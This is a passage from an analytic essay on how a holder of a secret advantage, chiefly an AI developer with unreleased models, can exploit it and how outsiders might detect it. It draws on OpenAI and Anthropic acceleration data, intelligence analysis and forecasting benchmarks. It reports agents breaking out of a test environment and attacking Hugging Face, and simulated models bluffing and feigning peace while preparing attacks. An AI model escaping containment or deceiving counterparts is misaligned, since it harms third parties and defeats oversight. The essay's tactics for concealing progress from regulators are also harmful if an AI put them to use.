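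If c = 0.2 and the target begins with a 50% suspicion that a spy is listening, a spy who is listening will strike by the fourth period at the latest. The target then knows about the spy and tells the truth only 60% of the time. In the model's scoring, the spy loses 0.25 per period when it knows nothing, 0 when it knows the truth, and 0.24 on average against a target that knows it is listening. Exposure therefore removes nearly all of the spy's advantage, even though the spy can still read every message.

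Bils and colleagues open with the real case of Andre Agassi, a tennis player who could predict an opponent's serve. He ignored this knowledge for most of the match and used it on the points that could give him a decisive lead.

Most people may lack that restraint. *Feigning ignorance for long-term gains* (Lee, 2023) describes a two-stage game of hide-and-seek in which some players could see where their opponents were hiding. A substantial share of them used the knowledge at once, although holding back would have earned them more. They had mostly predicted their opponents' suspicions correctly, so they seem to have understood the risk and taken the money anyway. The daily reminders to Ultra's users suggest that generals also found it hard to hold back.

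The game simplifies heavily by assuming that every period is equally important and that any bold act is certain to expose the spy. Bils and colleagues concede that this does not fit Enigma, and a spy with a good cover story could strike more than once.

### How quickly success stands out

Watchers of markets, games and battles often have a simpler tool than any of these models, which is to count wins. Suppose each decision is an even bet that luck would get right half the time. Over n independent bets, luck produces n/2 wins on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A holder who wins a share q of bets has (q − ½)n more wins than luck would give. Setting that surplus equal to three standard deviations gives the number of bets after which the holder will typically stand out:

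n = [3 ÷ (2q − 1)]²

The table also shows what the holder has won by then, if every bet risks the same amount.

| Win rate | Bets needed to stand out | Winnings by then, in single bets |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 5,600 | 225 |
| 55% | 900 | 90 |
| 60% | 225 | 45 |
| 75% | 36 | 18 |

A holder who wins 52% of the time could make one bet each working day for more than twenty years before the record looked odd, but at a hundred independent bets a day this would take under three months. A smaller edge on each bet also earns more in total before someone notices, because the winnings at that point are nine divided by 2q − 1, where q is the chance of winning each bet.

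Winning three standard deviations more than average is weak evidence of a secret advantage when the watcher has many suspects, because about one player in 740 does that well by luck. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) describes a test by Gómez-Cram and colleagues of all 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, an online market where people bet on events. If every account had been guessing, about 2,300 would still have passed the three-deviation threshold. The researchers used a different test and identified 1,950 accounts that might have traded on private information. A watcher who can narrow the list of suspects by other means needs to see far fewer wins to conclude that someone has an advantage.

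Counting wins also fails when the holder acts rarely. According to *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026), the Polymarket test covers only accounts that traded on at least ten events, which excludes an insider who cashes in once. Even without a run of wins, such a person's timing may look suspicious. *ForesightFlow* (2026) describes six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million by betting on a strike against Iran in the hours before the American and Israeli attack of February 2026.

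A holder who knows the outcomes in advance can evade a watcher who only counts wins by losing the small bets on purpose. Suppose the bet sizes are again 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, equally often. If the holder wins the three largest and loses the three smallest, it wins half of its bets, the average expected from chance, and still keeps 78% of the profit from winning them all. However, a watcher who weighted each result by its size would expect a surplus of three standard deviations after about thirty bets.

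Saving a secret advantage for big occasions can expose it, because the holder then does unusually well exactly when it matters most. Chess investigators face the same problem with players who consult a computer only in difficult positions. Turk and Polson (2026) showed in *Chess Signatures of Play* that a player can cheat this way without changing the standard measure, which is how often their moves match the computer's first choice. They proposed testing whether a player's accuracy rises after positions become hard, when an honest player's usually falls. In simulations, this test caught blatant cheats 98% of the time but subtle ones hardly ever. The equivalent test for a hidden lead would check whether an otherwise ordinary company or army does unusually well when the stakes are high. That requires a good record of the stakes as the holder saw them, which outsiders seldom have.

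### Losses, leftovers and bad estimates

Elisabeth Paulson and Christopher Griffin thought Axelrod and Iliev's formula an excellent start, but their main criticism in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* is that it leaves out the harm that exposure does to the secret's owner. Their example is the alleged American bugging of the German chancellor's phone, which damaged relations between the two countries when it became public. A model that omits such losses may encourage people to use their secrets too early and too often.

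The point is reasonable, though Axelrod and Iliev did say that the gain G(T) should include losses. If each use in the second example also carried a 90% chance of a penalty of 20, the best threshold would rise from 16 to 32, and the value of the secret would fall from 16.3 to about 6.1.

Paulson and Griffin's own model replaces the threshold with a date of first use, after which gains continue until discovery and losses follow it. If gains and losses per period are constant, the best choice is always to act at once or never. With a stealth of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, acting is worthwhile only if the loss in each period after exposure is less than about 12% of the gain in each period before it. Raising stealth to 0.8 raises the limit to about 56%.

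They also objected that the stakes are vague, since every situation seems high-stakes in a heated political climate, and that the formula draws the stakes independently each period, as if today's crisis had no bearing on tomorrow's. The second objection matters for war, where tension usually builds over weeks. In a growing crisis, a holder should often wait to use the advantage even though the stakes already exceed the usual threshold, because they will probably be higher on the next occasion.

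Exposure can also leave the holder better off than the formula implies. A company whose secret model is exposed still has the model, and loses only the part of its advantage that depended on others not knowing about it. If what remains is worth R, the expected loss from use falls from w(P − S)V to w(P − S)(V − R). This favors bolder use where the capability is valuable in itself, as in research. Where the target can remove the advantage by changing its defenses, the original formula still applies.

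All of this assumes that the holder knows persistence (P) and stealth (S), but a company that can't measure its own lead will be guessing at both. In the examples above, the losses from guessing wrong are tolerable. A holder who waits for stakes of 16 because it expects a persistence of 0.8, when the true figure is 0.3, gives up about 14% of what the secret could have earned. One who believes its stealth is 0.1 when it is really 0.8 gives up about 24% by being too careful. Axelrod worried more that leaders may be most confident in predicting their opponents when the stakes are large, which is when a mistaken guess about the enemy's suspicions does the most damage.

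## Speeding up AI research inside the developer

Developers already use their unreleased models to speed up AI research. To improve a model, researchers think of a change to the training method or the data, code it and test it in small experiments. They put the few ideas that work into a full training run, which occupies a large share of the company's chips for weeks or months. AI agents now write much of the code and help run the experiments. Once the new model is ready, developers use it in place of the old one to help build the next.

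Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a model designs and builds its successor with little human help. No developer has achieved this. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic's research arm expects that if one did, the pace of progress would depend almost entirely on available computing power.

All of this happens on the developer's own machines, so no outsider suffers a loss that needs explaining, unlike the Germans and Italians whenever a supply ship sank. In Axelrod and Iliev's formula, stealth is almost equal to persistence here, so a holder should use its lead this way all the time.

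### Counting agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. Before June the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (the computing needed to run a trained model), and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000.

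Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, a report for *Fortune*, wrote that the agents produced more than three days of research output for every day that humans worked. But OpenAI had counted the agents' running time, not their output. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to that total as one that fixes a serious bug in the same time.

The agents also needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, which probably skews the sample towards well-defined tasks. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown a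 lot.

OpenAI warned that the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time and hold back the rest. Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate this kind of limit. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster and leaves the rest as it was, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ k]

Suppose agents do 55% of the research work twelve times as fast. The research as a whole then goes only about twice as fast, because the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish and deciding what to try next, takes as long as before. Even if agents did their 55% instantly, the research would go only 2.2 times as fast.

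A rival who somehow saw OpenAI's bills for running AI agents would learn how heavily the company relied on its models, but could only guess how much faster its research was going.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic tried to estimate the pace of progress. Its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at double the pace from before AI contributed much, provided that automation could plausibly be the cause. Mowshowitz's post on the August report quotes the scenario that worries the company most, in which automated research produces an effective scale-up of between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

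According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

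The public sentence was accurate, but it didn't show how close the company was to its own threshold. A holder can hide much of the size of its lead this way without saying anything false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

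By October METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or by 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main measurements:

- On Anthropic's broad capability index, the one that put Model 2 slightly ahead of Mythos 5, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.
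- Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although staff described early signs that this might change soon.

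In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure for their own work, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR gave the polls little weight, and in May METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing. Both figures could still be right under Amdahl's law, because people who work twelve times faster at their desks must still wait for training runs.

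Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead started from Anthropic's code output. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the new code was as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, because an AI model can write a lot of code that a careful engineer would have left out.

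### How fast a private lead can grow

On 5 September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available. He said productivity had risen so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months. This is the clearest public claim that exclusive use of a model saved a developer a specific amount of time, but it is weak evidence because Sottiaux had a newly released model to promote and was describing only "some" plans, for work OpenAI meant to ship at its developer conference. Rivals may also have sped up with unreleased models of their own.

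Sottiaux made the claim only when other people were getting access to Astra. During the months when the advantage was exclusive, outsiders had no comparable information.

Liberty (2026), in *Living One Model Ahead*, a newsletter essay, quotes the claim and asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads. The basic arithmetic is simple. A developer that improves r times as fast as its rivals gains r − 1 months of lead every month:

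| Speed relative to rivals | Lead gained in six months | Lead gained in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 2 months | about 4 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 24 months |

METR's figure of two compares Anthropic with its own past, so it cannot be used directly in this table. If rivals had meanwhile sped up by a factor of 1.4, Anthropic would be about 1.43 times as fast as them and would extend its lead by roughly five months in a year.

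Releasing a model slows this process, because rivals can use it too. Liberty cites reports that Meta, which builds its own models, spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. If Anthropic kept its best model private, it would lose some of that money, but it would also deny Meta the help that Anthropic's own researchers get from the model.

### What outsiders can read

Public releases are the most obvious sign of faster research, and the developer controls them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compared Anthropic's progress with and without its unreleased models. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also made it hard to believe that the company had made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then returned to its old pace, as one could argue from the public models alone. The increase in the estimate is small compared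 with the margins of error, but the difference between a single jump and a lasting acceleration matters a great deal to a rival.

Informed outsiders had underestimated the speed-up. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated it at 1.6 times in engineering but only about 1.15 times in AI progress overall. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR published, so close readers had a warning. Without such disclosures, outsiders could probably have missed a doubling of research speed for much of a year.

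A holder that speeds up its research but keeps its usual release dates also reveals its lead, because each new model improves on the one before by more than usual. At twice the old pace, a release every six months would contain what used to be a year's progress. The holder can avoid this by releasing weaker versions, but would lose some sales.

A sudden price cut could be a subtler sign of a private advance, because better methods let a developer run a model of the same quality on fewer chips. It might equally mean that the company wanted more customers. A developer worried about revealing its lead could keep its prices unchanged and take the savings as profit, which outsiders would see only if it had to publish accounts.

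Rising compute prices may also be a sign of faster algorithmic progress. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that prices should rise if algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows, since each chip then does more valuable work. Prices can help in judging the whole industry, but they cannot identify the company that made the advance.

Hiring is ambiguous evidence because both success and ambition lead companies to recruit. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause of Anthropic's acceleration, so an observer who saw only the job advertisements could have attributed much of the progress to new staff rather than AI. It would be more telling if a developer stopped recruiting researchers and its models kept improving quickly, because something other than hiring would have to explain the progress.

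Chip purchases are weak evidence, like the electricity purchase in the earlier example. Outsiders also struggle to tell which chips were used for which models. When Mythos Preview appeared, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered whether unusually large amounts of computing power explained its strength, but found no reliable estimates of the computing power used for recent models. METR could rule out faster growth in computing power as the cause of Anthropic's wider acceleration only because it saw the internal figures.

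### How large a hidden data centre could be

Electricity demand sets a rough limit on the size of a secret site. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip that went on sale in 2022, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the server, network and cooling is included. Ten thousand of them need 14 megawatts, about the average demand of 12,000 American homes, and a developer could hide that at a big factory or a military base. A hundred thousand need 140 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection or a private power plant, and a million need more than most nuclear reactors produce.

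Newer chips do more work per watt, so a hidden site using the same power can have more computing capability every year. On these figures, a determined state could probably conceal a site with tens of thousands of chips, but it would have difficulty hiding hundreds of thousands from satellites, the grid operator and the chip suppliers at once.

A large developer has a much easier option, which is to do the secret work in data centres that everybody knows about.

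### Moving chips that are already there

OpenAI described how quickly a developer can move computing power from one job to another. On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the company confined the model to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well.) The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall.

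OpenAI's percentages imply that the other models had started with nearly three times Astra's allocation and that the total allocation fell by only about 2%. An observer who could perfectly measure the total use of those chips would have seen almost no change, even though well over half of the work on the company's most sensitive model had stopped.

In that case the chips moved between research projects. Taking chips from customers is harder to disguise, since users notice slower answers, tighter limits or higher prices. But a developer can first reduce the number of chips its public product needs, for instance by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. If customers use 60% of the chips and research uses 40%, a distilled model that serves the same customers with half the chips raises research's share to 70%. Research then has 75% more chips than before,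 and customers may see no difference.

A watcher could try to detect this by estimating how many chips the public service needs and comparing that with how many the company owns. The estimate depends on the number of users, how much each one uses the service and how efficiently the models run, and a developer with a hidden lead has probably improved that efficiency in secret. If customers actually needed 60% of the chips, an estimate off by up to a factor of two in either direction could fall anywhere from 30% to 120%.

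Liberty describes gains of this sort. OpenAI's engineers used Codex with Astra to write software for the company's own Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of a language model, that software ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. A company that kept such an improvement secret would gain computing power without buying more chips.

Agents make detection even harder. A traditional training run links thousands of chips for weeks, and its power use follows a different pattern from that of a public AI service. An agent doing research is a model answering requests, much as it would for a customer. As agents do more of the research, the computing behind it will look more like ordinary business.

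People inside the company have better information, but even METR did not get all of it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment.

### The case for a secret intelligence explosion

So far this section has considered a developer that works two or three times as fast as before. Some writers expect something more extreme, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they surpass people in every field within months or a few years. The 2025 essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company might go through one without the public knowing, and calls this outcome "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

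A developer that uses its lead to speed up its own AI research would have stronger motives for secrecy than most others with such a lead. If its best model is worth more as a researcher than as a product, the developer has less reason to sell it, and publicity might frighten a government into halting the project or taking it over.

The essay estimates that an intelligence explosion would cost between $70 million and $2 trillion. It uses $10–100 billion as a working figure, but the range is so wide that this is little more than a guess. The usual objection is that a company cannot raise that much without showing investors what they are paying for. In response, the essay cites private investors who have funded projects of that size, including the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money) and a $54 billion gas project. The company could also raise money by continuing to sell weaker models,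 or by using its better ones in a business such as quantitative finance.

The comparison with the tunnel is weak because the tunnel's investors knew what they were buying. Events in 2026 also support the objection. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's filing for a public share sale, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Because Anthropic needed public investors, it had to disclose publicly roughly how close it was. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

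**Computing power.** An intelligence explosion would need vast numbers of chips, and new data centres are visible from space. But according to the essay, developers would build most of the data centres before the explosion began, for reasons everybody already understands, and the explosion itself might last only a few months. It could be over by the time a watcher saw unusual orders for more chips.

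This is the strongest part of the case, and OpenAI's experience in August fits it. But if Anthropic's research arm is right that chips will limit progress once AI does the research, a developer with a secret lead will want all the computing power it can get during an intelligence explosion, and would have to choose between going faster and keeping its lead secret.

Hundreds of employees would normally have to know about the work, and some would leak it. The essay argues that AI workers can replace many of them. An AI cannot leave the building, its owner can record everything it writes and erase its memory, and a few senior researchers might direct thousands of copies. The company could move junior staff to other projects to avoid a noticeable wave of departures.

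That was still some way off at the end of 2026, when OpenAI's researchers were steering most of the longer tasks. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. An AI workforce may also be less discreet than the essay assumes. According to Kahn, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the project had been secret, the attack would have exposed it to an outside company.

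Foreign intelligence services might discover the project whatever the company did. They would have little reason to announce it, so the lead could stay hidden from the public and most governments even after a rival state found out. A reader of the essay doubted that a private lead would be as valuable as its holder hoped, because cheap models a step or two behind can do much of what the best ones do. The reader also thought the evidence so far was against secrecy, and suggested that if only one or two companies could attempt an intelligence explosion, governments could concentrate on watching those.

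Measuring a developer's speed-up would take time. METR needed eleven weeks inside Anthropic to estimate a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. A developer moving at ten times the old pace would make about two years' worth of progress in eleven weeks.

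## Intelligence analysis and strategic advice

A holder that wants to use its lead outside the research lab can start with information it already has. Governments and large companies collect far more material than their staff can review, including intercepted calls, satellite images, contracts, and newspapers in dozens of languages. Martin's *AI and Expertise*, an article from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes intelligence as leaders delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a specialist service. Better analysis improves the sense-making without changing what is collected.

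### What better analysis does with old material

The simplest gain comes from how much an AI can read. De Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimated in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question, and monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels to answer another.

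A model with broad enough knowledge can also connect facts that no single analyst would see together. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suggest this could expose secrets without any spying. They distinguish technological secrets, such as the physics that makes a weapon work, from social secrets, such as what ministers said about their war plans. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret, but outsiders published the same idea years later. A good enough AI could rediscover other technological secrets in the same way. Whether it could uncover social secrets depends on how predictable people are, but Pruet and colleagues think AI might one day reconstruct roughly what ministers said in private.

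Analysts also have to catch lies. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, cites a laboratory system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy from their faces, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98%, if one source in twenty is lying, about 28% of the people the system flags will be honest. Paid informants can also use AI to lie, by giving a language model the names of colleagues and some past reports and getting back plausible false intelligence to sell.

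A holder can also test its plans. Pruet and colleagues discuss traps, moves that look good until someone thinks far enough ahead. Suppose taking an undefended supply road gains ground for five moves and loses the army on the sixth. A staff that can think only five moves ahead will take the road, while one that can think six ahead will refuse it and may lay a similar trap for an enemy who can't. Better planning can therefore bring no benefit for a while and then a large one all at once.

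### Why the work is almost invisible

Intelligence analysis and strategic advice involve no contact with the target, because the material is already in the holder's files. Pruet and colleagues write that outsiders may find it "essentially impossible" to see work inside a small data centre.

The data centre could be very small. By one estimate, the roughly five million AI chips in the United States could write several times as much text in a day as there is in every book ever written. At that rate, 5,000 chips, half as many as a developer could hide at a big factory, could write as much as all those books in about a year.

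AI-written analysis is also easier to disguise than a decrypt. An Ultra message contained facts that only the enemy should have known, so anyone who saw it could guess where it came from. A good analytic report relies on evidence that its reader could have looked up, and able human staff might have written it.

The holder's own computers are a weak point, because a rival with access to the right system could read the analysis itself. In November 2026, *The New York Times* reported a breach of the CIA and two other US intelligence agencies that involved an AI-powered hacking tool, and investigators were considering possible Chinese involvement (Israel National News, *Cyberattack breaches CIA and two other US intelligence agencies*, 2026). Other observers see only decisions that also have innocent explanations, such as a navy putting to sea early or a company dropping a bid just before bad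 news.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Forecasting is the easiest part of analysis to score. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against the ten best AI bots on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

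For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome to the probability the professionals gave it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score for every round. The last column converts that average into how much less probability the bots typically gave the actual outcome.

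| Round | Bots' score | Shortfall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 11% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 16% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 18% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

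A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with them. The test takes its questions from prediction markets and from data series such as share prices. On the market questions, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters.

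In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the forecasters had worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. It also suspected that AI systems were copying market prices, which ForecastBench shows them. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

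Good Judgment has an interest in the answer, but an outsider's figures support the suspicion. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, examined the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the market price they had been given, and none beat it reliably. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so the humans did not reliably beat the market on this test either. Similarly, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that an earlier system matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but trailed the market consensus on harder questions.

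Public AI has therefore roughly caught up with the best people on short, well-defined questions. These tests have not yet shown that it can predict what a good market misses, and a hidden lead in analysis would have to include something like that ability. The tests are least informative about the questions that matter most to an intelligence service, such as whether a particular leader will risk a war, because such events are rare and provide little data.

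A holder could measure its own lead in private with a test like the one in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026). That test has 1,417 questions about past events, which the AI researches in a fixed library of 15 million documents. It can detect differences of 0.004 in the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

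An outsider would find it much harder than the government's own staff to detect better forecasting. The superforecasters' median forecast had an error score of 0.111 on one set of ForecastBench questions, about the same as someone who is 87% sure of every answer and right 87% of the time. Halving that error would be like being 94% sure and right 94% of the time. By the three-standard-deviation test used earlier for win rates, an outsider who saw only whether each decision turned out well would need about 200 comparable decisions to distinguish 94% from 87%. A government may not make that many in a decade, but its staff could score thousands of practice forecasts in a week.

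### Agencies and simulated crises

American intelligence agencies talk openly about adopting AI. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) describes changes at the CIA, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said the agency had to move fast and could not wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). But an agency that found its analysis had improved enormously would have good reason not to publish the figures, so public experiments are a better guide to what AI can do.

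In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The models bluffed without prompting, and signalled peace while preparing to attack. They also reasoned about what their opponent believed.

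The models' results in Payne's crisis games depended heavily on whether there was a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. AI played both sides, so these win rates don't show whether either model would beat a human. In an earlier experiment that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The models were more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the researchers described the scenario.

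No model in Payne's games ever gave way or withdrew, even under acute pressure. A planner who used them to predict whether an enemy would back down would have got the answer "no" every time, though the Soviet Union did back down over Cuba in 1962. Payne's models were well behind the best ones by the end of 2026, and newer ones may play more like people. But the holder of a secret lead would have few real crises to check its simulator against, so it could confidently act on a wrong prediction.

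### When leaders ignore the advice

Pruet and colleagues interviewed Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Another interviewee, retired general Jack Shanahan, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

Secrecy makes the problem worse, because a leader who doesn't know that a report came from a superhuman system will give it no more weight than any other memo. Some British officials threw away good decrypts for this reason, believing they came from unreliable spies. Telling the leader the source adds one more person who could reveal the lead. Even a leader who trusts the source needs more than a number. De Neufville points out that a bare probability is hard to use because decision-makers also want to know why something is likely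 and what would change it.

Politics can keep good analysis from reaching a leader. Curlee (2026) argues in *What They Want to Hear* that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to stay silent. A better model would not help an agency whose staff were afraid to pass on the model's conclusions.

### A buyer who always knows the limit

Suppose a company negotiates ten contracts a year with the same supplier, each worth $100 million to the company. The supplier's lowest acceptable price is equally likely to be anything from $60 million to $100 million, and only the supplier knows it. The company makes one final offer, which the supplier accepts or refuses.

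An offer of p million dollars succeeds with probability (p − 60) ÷ 40 and, if it succeeds, earns the company 100 − p million dollars. The best offer is therefore $80 million, which succeeds half the time and earns $10 million on average.

If the company's AI can work out the limit exactly from the supplier's accounts, job advertisements and past behaviour, the company can offer a few dollars more than the limit each time. Every offer then succeeds, and the average gain doubles to $20 million.

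The supplier may notice that it no longer refuses any offers. An ordinary buyer would get ten acceptances in a row only about once in 1,000 years of such contracts. The supplier may also notice that the offers rise and fall with a limit it thought was secret. This is the stronger evidence, and the company cannot remove it completely, because all the extra profit comes from matching offers to limits. If the offers were unrelated to the limits, the company could average no more than $10 million.

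The company can make the pattern less obvious. If it uses its knowledge on half the contracts, chosen at random, and offers $80 million on the rest, it earns an average of $15 million and is refused two or three times a year. An ordinary buyer would be refused three times or fewer in about one year in six, so counting refusals would prove little. But a supplier who compared each offer with its own limit would still find about five offers a year almost exactly at that limit. To hide those, the company would have to pay a few million more than it needed to.

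A supplier that became suspicious would probably look for an informer or a hidden microphone, not a superhuman AI. The company's model would stay secret, but the supplier might start setting its limits differently or planting false clues, which would reduce the company's profits. An innocent employee might also lose their job because of the search.

### Why human spies may matter more

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argued in the agency's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in March 2026 that AI will make human spies more valuable.

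Mulligan compares intelligence to betting on horses, where gamblers compete against each other. In the 1980s a few of them used data and statistical models to win enormous sums. Now every serious gambler has the models and the odds reflect them, so the advantage is returning to people who can spot a slightly lame horse. In the same way, once every state has excellent AI analysis, the advantage will come from facts the AI cannot reach, such as a foreign leader's intentions or files on a computer with no network connection.

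Mulligan also expects AI to make convincing disinformation common. Suppose a country makes ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value, and nobody can tell them apart by listening. Only one intercepted call in eleven, or 9%, is then real, and better analysis of the recordings won't help. A human agent who knows which calls took place can identify the real ones without knowing what anyone said. Finally, Mulligan argues that AI may make electronic messages easier to fake or intercept, so that agents return to old methods such as leaving messages in hiding places.

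The betting argument applies only after other countries catch up. Until then, the holder, like the gamblers of the 1980s, has an advantage that will fade as the tools spread. By Axelrod and Iliev's formula, this is a reason to use an analytic lead early and often. The argument about fake calls applies from the start, because a target can flood its own phone lines with them without knowing that anyone has a better model.

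Mulligan thinks that learning some of a leader's intentions will always require a human source, while Pruet and colleagues think AI might infer much of them. The forecasting tests support Mulligan's view for now, since neither AI nor superforecasters have reliably beaten the market on political and other one-off events. His claim is also modest. He accepts that AI could produce better intelligence than spies and that there may be fewer spies, and argues only that each additional human source will be worth more.

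A holder that sends out spies to fill gaps in its analysis takes on a risk of exposure that the analysis alone does not carry. Mulligan expects AI to make spies easier to catch, because cameras record everyone who visits a hiding place and software can search the recordings for odd behaviour. A security service that cannot investigate everyone who drops a paper cup can still investigate every cup dropped by a suspected intelligence officer.

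## Codebreaking and cyber espionage

A holder with a strong enough AI may be able to get an enemy's secrets without sending anyone abroad, either by recording enciphered messages and breaking the cipher or by entering the computers that store the plain text. Mulligan expects AI to threaten encryption by finding mistakes in the software that applies it, by fooling people with more convincing fakes, and perhaps by defeating the mathematics. A mathematical attack is the hardest to detect because it needs no contact with the enemy's people or machines.

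### Reading recorded traffic

Most secure internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. Each computer sends one number and keeps a related number private. In principle anyone could work out the private number from the public one, but published methods would take far too long to be useful. If the holder of the AI lead had a much faster secret method, it could take a recording of the connection, compute the key on its own machines and read the rest of the conversation.

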